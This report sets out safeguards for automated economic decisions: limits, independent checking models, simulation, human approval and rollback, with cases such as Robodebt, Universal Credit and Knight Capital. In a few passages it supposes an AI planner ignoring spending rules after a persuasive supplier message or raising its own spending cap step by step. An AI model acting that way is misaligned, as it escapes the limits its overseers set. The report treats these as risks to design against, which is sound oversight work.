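# Safeguards for automated economic decisions: limits, independent models, simulation, human approval and rollback

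## Automated economic decisions and the five safeguards

An automated economic decision is a choice about producing, buying, trading or paying that software makes with little or no human involvement at the moment of choice. Such software now sets the output of power stations, trades shares, and calculates benefits for millions of households. People use it because it is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can also make mistakes quickly and consistently. Five safeguards are meant to contain those mistakes: limits on what the software may do, independent models that check its output, simulation of changes before they take effect, human approval of certain decisions, and ways to undo errors.

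In this report, a planner is any automated system that makes or proposes economic decisions, whether it uses fixed rules, optimisation, machine learning or an AI agent (a language model that can operate tools and accounts). A planner should have a mandate, a written statement of the decisions it may take, their purpose and their limits.

### Three planners at work

Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand from moment to moment. ERCOT's *Real Time 101* (2026), a set of training slides from the operator of most of the Texas grid, lists three jobs for the dispatch program: match generation with demand, manage congestion on the lines, and keep the cost as low as possible. Generators offer power at a price, and the program picks the cheapest combination that the lines can carry. Suppose a city needs 400 megawatts. Plant A offers 300 at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, and plant B offers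 300 at 50 dollars. The cheapest plan takes all 300 from A and 100 from B, for 11,000 dollars an hour. If the line from A can carry only 250, the program takes 250 from A and 150 from B, and the cost rises to 12,500 dollars an hour.

Each generator then receives a target output for the next five minutes, according to ESIG's *ERCOT Regulation Service*. ERCOT's *Real-Time Market* page also lists five minutes as the normal interval, so the dispatch program, which ERCOT overhauled in December 2025, normally runs 288 times a day. *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch for Real-Time Energy Market Clearing* (Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) reports that US grid operators generally use the same interval. It also reports that all their dispatch programs are deterministic, meaning they plan for one expected future, and that most consider only a single interval. These simplifications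 limit the programs when wind and solar output is uncertain.

In financial markets, the planner decides whether to trade, when, at what price and how much. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook entry *algorithmic trading* defines the term as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines such features of an order, with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to a trading venue. Automated execution continues to grow across European share and derivatives markets, according to The TRADE's *ESMA issues algorithmic trading-focused briefing*. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, gave the briefing to national supervisors in February 2026 and included a section on artificial intelligence, citing its extended use in trading.

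Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, is calculated once a month. About 7 million households were on it in May 2026, based on the government's *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026*, which reports that 3.3 million households, or 47 per cent of the total, had deductions that month. *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* (Griffiths, 2021) describes the calculation. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures to the benefits department, where a program subtracts part of the household's earnings from its maximum award. In 2020 it subtracted 63 per cent of earnings, after a "work allowance" for parents and some disabled people.

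There is a good case for automating this. *Universal credit and access to justice*, from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that has fought the department in court, notes that the department processed nearly one million claims in a fortnight early in the pandemic, partly because the computer calculates awards by itself. Griffiths also credits 10,000 Universal Credit staff, and thousands of civil servants from elsewhere in government, who processed new claims by hand.

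### Advising and acting

A planner advises if its output changes nothing until a person adopts it, as when a program gives a fund manager a list of shares worth buying. It acts if its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes, as with the grid program and the benefit calculator.

Law and official usage do not always follow this line. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, allows a computer to make a benefit decision, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. The guide of Services Australia, Australia's benefits agency, lists a similar power in a 1999 Act. Yet *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, records that the UK department maintains it makes no automated decisions and only automates rule-based steps.

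Financial regulators have had the same trouble. *RTS 6* (2015), a draft EU technical standard, proposed to exempt investment algorithms from testing only if people carried out their orders by non-automated means. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a note by the law firm CMS, reports ESMA's view that trading can count as algorithmic even if a person intervenes before the order is sent, since the algorithm may already have set its terms. That seems right, because when a person approves whatever appears on the screen, the algorithm is in effect acting rather than advising.

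In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that the more an AI agent in scientific computing can change, and the harder its changes are to reverse, the stronger the justification needed to trust it. An assistant that only reads and summarises logs needs little supervision, while an agent with the credentials to alter a simulation and submit the job needs much more.

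### Why such decisions need special care

Speed is the most obvious reason. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than 400 million dollars in under an hour in 2012 when faulty software flooded the market with orders. According to *MiFID II*, a note by the law firm Linklaters, the 2022 flash crash in Nordic share markets led ESMA to examine firms' pre-trade controls, the checks an order must pass before it reaches the market.

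A planner also applies the same rule to everyone who fits it, whereas a clerk who misapplies a rule harms only the people whose files they handle. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients by averaging their yearly income, is the notorious case, but the UK's Universal Credit shows the problem more clearly. It counts wages by the date on which they arrive. When payday falls on a weekend or bank holiday, many employers pay early, so two salaries can be counted in one assessment month and none in the next. Four single mothers challenged this, and the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes what it cost them.

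One of the four, Claire Woods, earned 776 pounds a month. With the 2020 work allowance of 292 pounds, the program deducts 63 per cent of the remaining 484 pounds from the award in an ordinary month, which is about 305 pounds, or 610 over two months. If both salaries fall into one month, it deducts 63 per cent of 1,260 pounds, about 794, and nothing the month after. Someone in her position loses 184 pounds, if the award is large enough to bear the deduction, because the allowance goes unused in the month without wages. Many thousands of other claimants were in the same position. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, traces the double counting to the design of the computer system.

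Lady Justice Rose held that the department had read its own regulation correctly but that its refusal to make an exception was irrational. The department's witness had estimated that the cheapest rebuild of the calculator would cost about 7.35 million pounds, and that a manual correction would take an hour and a half of staff time for each claimant. Rose doubted that such a drastic repair was necessary, since the paydays that will fall on a weekend can be worked out years ahead.

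People also react to planners, and their reactions can defeat the planners' purpose. Universal Credit exists in part to encourage paid work. Griffiths and her colleagues interviewed 90 claimants in 53 households and found working mothers who had cut their hours or left their jobs because managing the claim on top of work and childcare was too much. Interviews on this scale show that this happens, but not how common it is. In the Johnson case, the claimants gave examples, which Rose thought realistic, of how people could time their pay to raise their awards.

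Some harm remains after the correction. Claimants whose award fell sharply for a month paid overdraft fees, interest on short-term loans and, in some cases, court fees to stop an eviction. The larger payment that followed did not reimburse any of these costs.

### The dispute over planning by computer

Economists debated the limits of central planning before computers could do the planning. Ludwig von Mises held that without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods have no true market prices, so a central board cannot allocate resources efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a well-informed board could set prices and production targets itself. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that the facts that matter are scattered among people on the spot, an argument Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) restate in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. For example, a carrier knows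 of a half-empty lorry, and a shopkeeper knows of surplus stock. People cannot put much of this knowledge into words, or cannot pass it on in time. A planner's data are therefore never complete, and assuming that they are ignores the problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein extends the argument to AI in a working paper that The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises. One of his examples is a contest in which 160 research teams applied machine learning to years of data on families and predicted the next year's outcomes only slightly better than chance.

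Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralisation, because it turns unspoken know-how into transferable data and lets one decision-maker process far more of it. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. Joint direction by headquarters multiplies the marginal value of a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of that value which the manager could realise alone. Central ownership is certain to do better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α, so with α at 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent. If local knowledge cannot leave the manager, local ownership does better, as Hayek concluded. Once AI makes that knowledge transferable, central ownership can again do better. The result depends on how much knowledge transfers, which the model takes as given. Incentives are a separate obstacle, and *Max*, a thought experiment about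 an AI that runs an economy with unlimited computing power, concludes that planning by quantities would still fail because of them. It finds taxes and subsidies on top of market prices more promising.

Today's planners attempt much less than this but still run into Hayek's problem on a small scale. The benefit program, for example, received the exact amount of each salary but did not account for the month it was for.

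### A medical-supplies agency

Suppose a public agency buys medical supplies for 200 hospitals. The agency and its figures are invented. It spends 730 million euros a year, or 2 million a day, and its planner places about 400 automatic orders a day, two per hospital, averaging 5,000 euros each. The planner's mandate lets it reorder listed products from approved suppliers to keep every hospital stocked at the lowest cost, but not choose which hospitals go short when a product runs out.

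Suppose someone records a box of 100 gloves in the catalogue as a box of 10. The planner then orders ten times as many boxes as it should. A clerk who made this mistake on one hospital's normal order of 5,000 euros would overspend by 45,000. If each of the 200 hospitals has a glove order due that week, the planner spends 10 million euros instead of 1 million, and the excess equals four and a half days of the agency's entire spending.

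The five safeguards act on a decision in this order, four of them before it takes effect and one afterwards:

1. An authority limit is a cap on amount, rate, scope or duration, enforced by something the planner cannot alter, and it catches the decision that is out of bounds, such as a 50,000-euro glove order, whatever the cause.
2. An independent model, which its builders design so that it is unlikely to share the planner's mistakes, catches the decision that is within bounds and wrong: 5,000 euros of gloves for a hospital with a full storeroom.
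3. Simulation catches trouble that appears only when many decisions combine or other people respond, as when a new rule sends all 200 hospitals to one cheap supplier and empties its warehouse.
4. Human approval is there for the decision that the planner has no authority to make, however good its arithmetic, and the choice of which hospitals go short is one of these.
5. Rollback, a return to an earlier state by restoring old software or rules, reversing transactions, or both, limits the damage from errors that got past everything else.

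Few orders go through all five safeguards. A routine order passes the limits and the checking model in seconds and goes out. The agency uses simulation mostly to test changes to the planner itself, such as a new forecast or a new rule for choosing suppliers. It can then try the change at a few hospitals before extending it to the rest. Decisions that would change goals, legal powers, people's rights or the planner's own limits cross what may be called the constitutional boundary, and they need approval from people with the authority to make them. An order can't be rolled back once a hospital has opened the boxes, because the supplier will not accept the return. The agency then has to rely on compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a negotiated refund.

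DeBardeleben advises against letting the process that proposes an action be its only approver and auditor. A second check helps only if it can fail separately from the first. If the agency's checking model reads the same catalogue as the planner, the wrong box size causes the same error in both, and the glove order passes the check. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A cap in euros does not depend on how many gloves are in a box, so it would still stop the order.

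## Deciding which decisions to delegate and which to reserve for people

Work on a planner starts with its mandate, meaning the decisions it will make. Setting limits, building a checking model and training reviewers all depend on knowing these decisions. Whether to delegate a decision depends on how risky that would be, and on whether the planner should have the authority to make it at all, even if the risk is low.

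### Sorting decisions by risk

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers five criteria for the question of risk. They come from software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and attack it to find its flaws, but they apply to economic decisions with little change:

- Consequence is how severe the harm would be if the decision were wrong.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo the decision, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five, because it turns an error into a cost.
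- Time-criticality compares how long the decision can wait with how long a competent person needs to review it.
- Verifiability is whether a check exists that does not depend on the planner. A second AI model counts only if measurements show that it does not tend to miss the planner's own errors.
- Exposure to manipulation is whether someone with an interest in the outcome can shape the planner's information, as a supplier does by understating its stock to raise the price.

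Ghanem combines these into a rule that sets the highest level of autonomy allowed for each kind of decision. L0, the level below the four in the table, is work that people do themselves.

| Level | Who does what | When the rule permits it |
|---|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | The planner acts, and people hear of it afterwards or not at all | The decision is minor, easy to undo, independently checkable and hard to manipulate |
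| L3, bounded autonomy | The planner acts within bounds that an accountable person set in advance; a supervisor can stop it and audits a sample | There is no time for review, and the decision is easy to undo or to check; or it misses only one of the conditions for L4 |
| L2, approval | The planner prepares the decision, and a person approves or rejects it | The decision is serious or hard to undo, and there is time to review it |
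| L1, advice | The planner proposes; a person decides and acts | No independent check exists, and the decision is serious or open to manipulation |

The dispatch of power stations fits L3, because no operator can review a new plan for the whole grid every five minutes. Instead, people decide in advance the bounds within which the program may act. If a decision is too urgent for review and falls outside those bounds, Ghanem says the machine must not make it.

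A decision can fit more than one row, and since each row sets a maximum, the cautious reading is that the lower one applies. But taken literally, this would send every glove order at the medical-supplies agency to a person, because nobody can return an opened box. At 400 orders a day and three minutes each, approvals would take reviewers 20 hours a day, and Ghanem expects that reviewing every order would catch fewer errors than auditing a sample.

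A better test for delegating a decision is whether someone can undo the loss it causes. A hospital that orders too many gloves can order fewer next month. Money is easy to send back, but going without it harms people in the meantime, as the Universal Credit claimants' overdraft fees show.

### The constitutional boundary

Suppose the agency's planner could raise its own spending cap by 10% at a time. Each increase would be small and easy to check, and anyone could undo it in seconds, so under the risk criteria it could go ahead without review. But eight increases would more than double the cap.

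A planner should make only choices within rules, and it is a mistake to treat a change to the rules as one of them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) takes this distinction from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who in 1962 separated the choice of rules from choices within rules. Five tests help to tell the two apart, and a decision counts as a change to the rules if the answer to any of them is yes.

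1. Does the decision change the objective? The agency's planner keeps hospitals stocked at the lowest cost. Favouring local suppliers may be good policy, but it is a different goal. Ghanem points out that every automated check compares a result with a stated requirement, so none can detect that the requirement itself is wrong.
2. Does it change the legal basis? This covers any decision that needs a power the law has not given, or that depends on a new reading of the law.
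3. Does it change an individual's rights? Examples are stopping a payment, refusing a treatment or declaring that someone owes a debt.
4. Does it change who holds power? Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems have themselves become centres of power, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their case is largely conceptual, and the test does not depend on it. A planner that sends every order for a drug to one manufacturer, because it is always slightly cheaper, may leave the agency with no other source. Each order is routine, so people have to apply this test to patterns and standing rules as well as to single decisions.
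5. Does it change the planner's own limits? Ghanem reserves for people any change to the bounds, any retraining or replacement of a model and any switching off of a control. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, a design for an economy of AI agents, draw a similar line: the agents set budgets and deadlines, while people set the rules by which the system evaluates the agents.

A decision beyond the boundary may still be good, but the people who make it need authority over the matter. For example, the agency's board can change its purchasing goals, but only a legislature can change the law.

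### Six decisions at the agency

Applying both questions to the agency gives the following result.

| Decision | What settles it | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder gloves for one hospital | Minor, and the next order can correct it, but the checking model still reads the planner's own catalogue | L3 |
| Replace a late delivery with the same product from another approved supplier, at night | No buyer is on duty; the product code and contract price are easy to check | L3 |
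| Buy 400,000 euros of ventilator filters from a seller who takes no returns | Serious and hard to undo; the offer stands for a day and a review takes two hours | L2 |
| Triple a hospital's supply of a scarce antibiotic because it reports three times the usual need | The cause may be an outbreak or hoarding, and the hospital supplies the only data | L1 |
| Choose which hospitals go short | Changes the objective and affects patients' rights | People decide |
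| End supply to a hospital that has not paid for six months | May breach a legal duty to supply, affects patients' rights and gives the agency power over the hospital | People decide |

Gloves could move up to L4 once the checking model has its own source for pack sizes. The antibiotic could move up if the agency obtained infection figures that the hospital does not control. The level therefore depends partly on the checks the agency has built, and an agency that wants more automation can build better ones.

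Shortages are different because better data would not give the planner the authority to rank patients. People can still do most of the work before a shortage begins. If the board has decided that intensive care comes first and that the remaining hospitals share the rest in proportion to their number of beds, the planner can apply this rule within minutes. The board must write the rule itself, and it should also hear the case for any hospital that the rule treats badly.

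Someone outside the purchasing department must decide whether to end supply, because that department has an interest in collecting the debt. The planner can still report the arrears and estimate how many patients would have to go elsewhere.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed the tests of legal basis and individual rights. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, devised the scheme in late 2014 to recover money from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The government expected the package that included it to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019.

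In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach describes how Robodebt raised debts. The department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who did not received a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

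Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, had no work in the other 13, and reported all of this correctly. The program would divide her yearly total of 26,000 dollars by 26 and assume that she had earned 1,000 in every fortnight. It would therefore treat 1,000 dollars as unreported in each fortnight without work, or 13,000 in all. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, which simplifies the real rates, she would receive a bill for 6,500 dollars while owing nothing. The fortnights she worked would not offset this, because the program counted only those in which the average exceeded her report. She would be billed even though her reported earnings for the year matched the total in the tax records.

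She could avoid the bill by proving what she had earned each fortnight, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and many people no longer had their payslips. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who warned about it in 2017, told his university's magazine, ANU Reporter, that lawmakers had amended the benefit rules more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. Averaging therefore penalised people for doing work that the rules encouraged.

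The scheme was unlawful because the Social Security Act 1991 ties a benefit to what a person actually earned or received in each fortnight, and a yearly average does not show that. The government eventually conceded that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis. Australian law already let computers make benefit decisions, so the fault lay in the averaging, which would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it.

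Several people could have stopped Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the Social Security Act, warned that averaging annual income to calculate fortnightly entitlements might not be consistent with the Act. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief advising that the law would have to change. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and included a statement that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. Catherine Holmes, who led the later public inquiry, found that Morrison should have asked why the legal position had reversed within weeks. The committee had approved the scheme without being asked to decide whether to use averaging, which was the decision that mattered.

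There was another chance in 2017. The department paused the scheme that January after public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. He concluded in April that it complied with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials of the other department in 2015. The commission cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred neither Wilson nor Withnell for prosecution, because a criminal court could not admit key parts of the evidence.

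The tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it. Holmes found that Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law.

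By then the government had claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. It cancelled the debts and promised to refund what it had wrongly collected. A settlement in 2021 added 112 million, and in June 2026 Beach approved another of up to 548.5 million, made up of 475 million for compensation, 60 million for administration and 13.5 million for legal costs. The two settlements total up to 660.5 million, or about 1.4 billion with the refunds.

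The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars. That matches the sum of all the debts and both settlements, so it appears to include about a billion dollars that the government claimed but never collected. About 116,000 people have registered for the new settlement. Those who choose a fixed payment will receive 1,750 or 1,000 dollars, and Services Australia expects these payments between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

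The average debt was about 4,070 dollars. An official rating each debt separately by risk might well have put them at L3, since each was modest, refundable and open to correction by the recipient. Beach refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a debt. Refunds could not reverse those deaths, and assessing debts one at a time would have missed this harm. The test of legal basis would have stopped the scheme before it started, because government lawyers had already advised that it lacked a legal basis.

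### What the law reserves for people

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Benefit agencies normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

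The EU's Court of Justice has read the article broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, a German credit agency argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This agrees with the view that a planner is acting if people approve whatever it proposes. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

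Legislators, by contrast, have been moving toward looser rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The UK, which had kept the article after leaving the EU, loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general prohibition now covers only decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Other decisions need safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

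The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who build or use "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's output, override it and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

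The United States has no general equivalent. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies to federal agencies. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used for many benefit decisions qualifies. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, keep them under human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum gave them a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. It replaced the previous administration's year-old memorandum, and a future administration could replace this one as easily.

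The AI Act and the American memorandum would probably not have covered Robodebt. The AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's division by 26, and the memorandum has a similar exclusion. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind, but a government could still claim that a law authorised the decision, as Australia's did. The article also protects only individuals, so it would not stop the agency's planner from ending supply to a hospital. The agency has to reserve that decision for people in its own mandate.

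### Who draws the line

The person who applies the five tests may want a particular answer. The officials behind Robodebt in effect considered whether their scheme changed the legal basis and wrote that it did not. Ghanem's rule has the same weakness, because the person responsible for the system sets the thresholds for "low" and "high". Staff can also misapply the tests in the opposite direction, by declaring routine work constitutional to keep it away from the planner.

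One answer is to fix the boundary in advance, in a higher tier of rules that require a more demanding procedure to amend. In Ghoroghi's version, written for AI agents that run buildings and cities, these rules also bind every agent, govern how the lower rules change, and are enforced by mechanisms separate from the agents. People write these rules before they know which side of a future dispute they will be on, so they have less reason to slant them. The agency could let managers change reorder levels in a day, but require two-thirds of the board and 30 days' public notice to alter the list of reserved decisions.

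Robodebt shows the limit of this answer. Australia already had a higher rule, the Social Security Act, which could be amended only by a vote in Parliament. Officials avoided the vote by describing the scheme as no change. Ruan and Zhang, who work at a blockchain foundation, would put the higher rules into code that only people can alter, and they claim that this makes unconstitutional rules impossible. That is plausible for a spending cap, but code cannot determine whether a way of calculating debts has a basis in law. The code would also restrain only the agents, not the people who own them.

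The person who classifies a decision should not be the one who wants it made. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question, and record whether the government's own solicitor agrees. It also recommended that officials be legally required to help the Ombudsman, and that a body have the power to audit automated decisions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

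The agency could copy the principle. A lawyer outside the purchasing department would classify each new type of decision, and any hospital or auditor could object. After an objection, the planner could not make the decision until the board had ruled. Because a hospital could use this to stall a decision it disliked, the board would need a deadline, perhaps ten days.

These safeguards cannot bind a government that is determined to ignore them. Holmes wrote in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that preventing another Robodebt "will depend on the will of the government of the day". Fixed rules also have a drawback, since a bad rule lasts longer if it is hard to amend. Ghoroghi treats as open questions how hard the rules should be to amend, who should audit the system that enforces them, and what recourse people have if it wrongly blocks a decision.

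## Setting limits on what the system can spend, change or commit

If the medical-supplies agency's written mandate limits its planner to 3 million euros a day, a faulty planner can still spend 10 million. That rule becomes an authority limit only when a check between the planner and the money blocks any order that would take the day's total past 3 million. The check is crude because it does not consider whether an order is sensible, but for the same reason it keeps working when the planner's data, reasoning or memory has gone wrong.

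### Six kinds of limit

A per-action limit caps a single decision. The agency's limit is 50,000 euros per order, ten times the average. This is too high for gloves, because the wrong box size turns a normal order of 5,000 euros into one of exactly 50,000, which the limit allows. A separate limit of 15,000 euros on glove orders would block it.

Caps on single orders do little to limit total spending. At 400 orders a day, the planner could spend 20 million euros, ten times the normal amount, without exceeding the cap on any order. If nothing limits the number of orders, it could spend even more by splitting large purchases into small ones. The agency therefore also needs a limit per period, which it sets at 3 million euros a day, 1.5 times its normal spending.

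The other four kinds limit how fast things change, whom the planner deals with, what it may do and for how long.

| Limit | The agency's setting | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | 50,000 euros an order, or 15,000 for gloves | Many small orders |
| Per period | 3 million euros a day | A small overspend that lasts for months |
| Rate of change | No supplier's weekly orders may grow by more than 25% | Steady growth, which doubles the orders in just over three weeks |
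| Counterparty | Approved suppliers only, with at most 400,000 euros a day to each | Several approved suppliers with the same owner |
| Scope | Listed products, and no contract longer than 90 days | Bad choices among the listed products |
| Expiry | The planner's authority lapses after 90 days unless a manager renews it | Renewal out of habit |

Rate limits are common in engineering. For example, a power station can raise its output by only so many megawatts a minute, and a grid's dispatch program has to stay within that limit. The agency can also limit how quickly the planner changes settings, for instance by letting the planner alter no more than 50 reorder levels a day.

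A daily cap can miss most of the cost of a commitment because the agency pays it later. If the planner could sign a three-year storage contract at 2,000 euros a day, the first day's payment would use little of the daily cap, but the agency would owe 2.19 million euros in total. The 90-day limit rules out that contract. For shorter contracts, the agency should count the full cost against the daily cap on the day the planner signs.

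### Keeping limits out of the planner's reach

A limit inside the planner can fail along with the planner. If an optimisation program reads prices in the wrong unit, its spending constraint uses the wrong unit too. A spending rule in an AI agent's instructions is even less reliable because it is only text, which the agent may misread, lose track of, or ignore after a persuasive message from a supplier. A separate service, with its own passwords and running total, should therefore check the limit.

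Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a design of this kind for AI agents in companies. An agent that wants to act sends a request stating who is asking, what action it wants to take, on what, and in what circumstances. A separate program, the policy kernel, checks the request against written rules and returns a decision. It can attach obligations, such as getting a person's approval or logging the action. The kernel is deterministic, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer, however persuasive the agent's reasons are. Raghav and colleagues work for a company in this business, and their paper describes the architecture without reporting how well it works in practice.

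A deterministic check can still go wrong if the facts in the request are wrong. If the planner reports the day's total as 2 million euros when it is really 2.9 million, the limit would let through 900,000 euros too much. The agency's limit service should add up the orders that pass through it and take prices from the signed contracts, rather than rely on the planner's figures.

The agency should also have different parties request, approve and carry out each payment. If one party does all three, a single mistake or stolen password is enough to send the money. The planner requests the payment, the limit service approves it, and the finance department's payment system pays only if the invoice matches both the order and the hospital's record of what arrived. The planner has no access to the bank account.

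Someone else must also maintain the list of approved suppliers. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled the planner could add his own company and order from it without exceeding any limit. Separating the jobs would also offer no protection if one administrator's password opened all three systems. These controls don't slow routine orders, because software can do all three jobs in seconds and only requests above a limit wait for a person.

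### How much a limit can save

Limits make it possible to calculate the worst case in advance. If the planner can spend at most C per period, and T periods pass between its first bad decision and the moment someone stops it, then the most it can spend in that time, called the exposure bound, is C × T.

For the agency, C is 3 million euros a day. If nobody notices a fault for four days, the planner can spend at most 12 million, which is 4 million more than normal. With only the cap of 50,000 euros an order, it could spend up to 80 million, or 72 million more than normal. The excess figures assume that the hospitals still get their usual supplies. If the planner spends the entire budget on gloves, the agency could lose all 12 million, less whatever it recovers by selling them.

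The bound holds only if every payment counts toward the limit. If the daily total resets at midnight, a system that develops a fault at 23:50 can spend 3 million before midnight and another 3 million just after. Capping the total over any 24 consecutive hours prevents this.

Cutting T from four days to two halves the bound, just as halving the cap C would, but without blocking any legitimate orders. The agency could shorten T by alerting a buyer whenever spending passes 2.5 million in a day. Expiry limits also help, because a planner whose authority lapses after 90 days cannot continue a fault past that point, even if nobody notices it.

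Small errors are harder to contain. An overspend of 5%, or 100,000 euros a day, stays well below the daily cap. If it continues until the annual audit, it costs 36.5 million euros, nine times the excess in the four-day case. A cap of 750 million euros on spending over any 365 consecutive days, 20 million above normal, would stop it after 200 days.

The bound covers only money spent. A planner that stops ordering insulin does far more harm than one that buys too many gloves, but it spends less than usual, so a spending cap cannot detect the problem. The agency therefore also needs floors, such as an alarm whenever a hospital's stock of an essential drug falls below ten days' use.

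### Knight Capital

The failure of Knight Capital's controls on 1 August 2012 shows the danger of setting a limit without connecting it to anything that enforces it. At the time, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

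Knight had a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a trading program for small investors, and Knight wrote code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers.

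Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it sending orders after it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused an order marker that had formerly switched Power Peg on. This would have been harmless if Knight had deleted Power Peg from every server. But during the installation of the new code, which began on 27 July, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check.

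From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker activated Power Peg, which had no counter and so kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. From 212 small customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about 3.5 billion dollars of shares it did not want and having sold about 3.15 billion dollars of shares it did not have. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, and prices moved by more than 10%. It lost over 460 million dollars, or roughly 10 million a minute.

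Knight had a limit that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to orders received before the opening, as these 212 had been. Knight also had a $2 million cap on the 33 Account, where the unwanted shares were piling up, but it had not linked the cap to the system that sent orders, so nothing happened when the account exceeded it. There was no automatic cap on the firm's total exposure.

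The unwanted positions came to about 6.65 billion dollars, more than 3,000 times the account's limit of 2 million. At that morning's average pace, they would have reached the limit in about a second. If the cap had worked instantly and Knight had lost the same share of the smaller sum, about 7%, it would have lost around 140,000 dollars. In practice it would have lost more, since orders already on their way to the exchanges would still have gone through. Knight's position limits for some trading groups had a related flaw, as they ignored outstanding orders.

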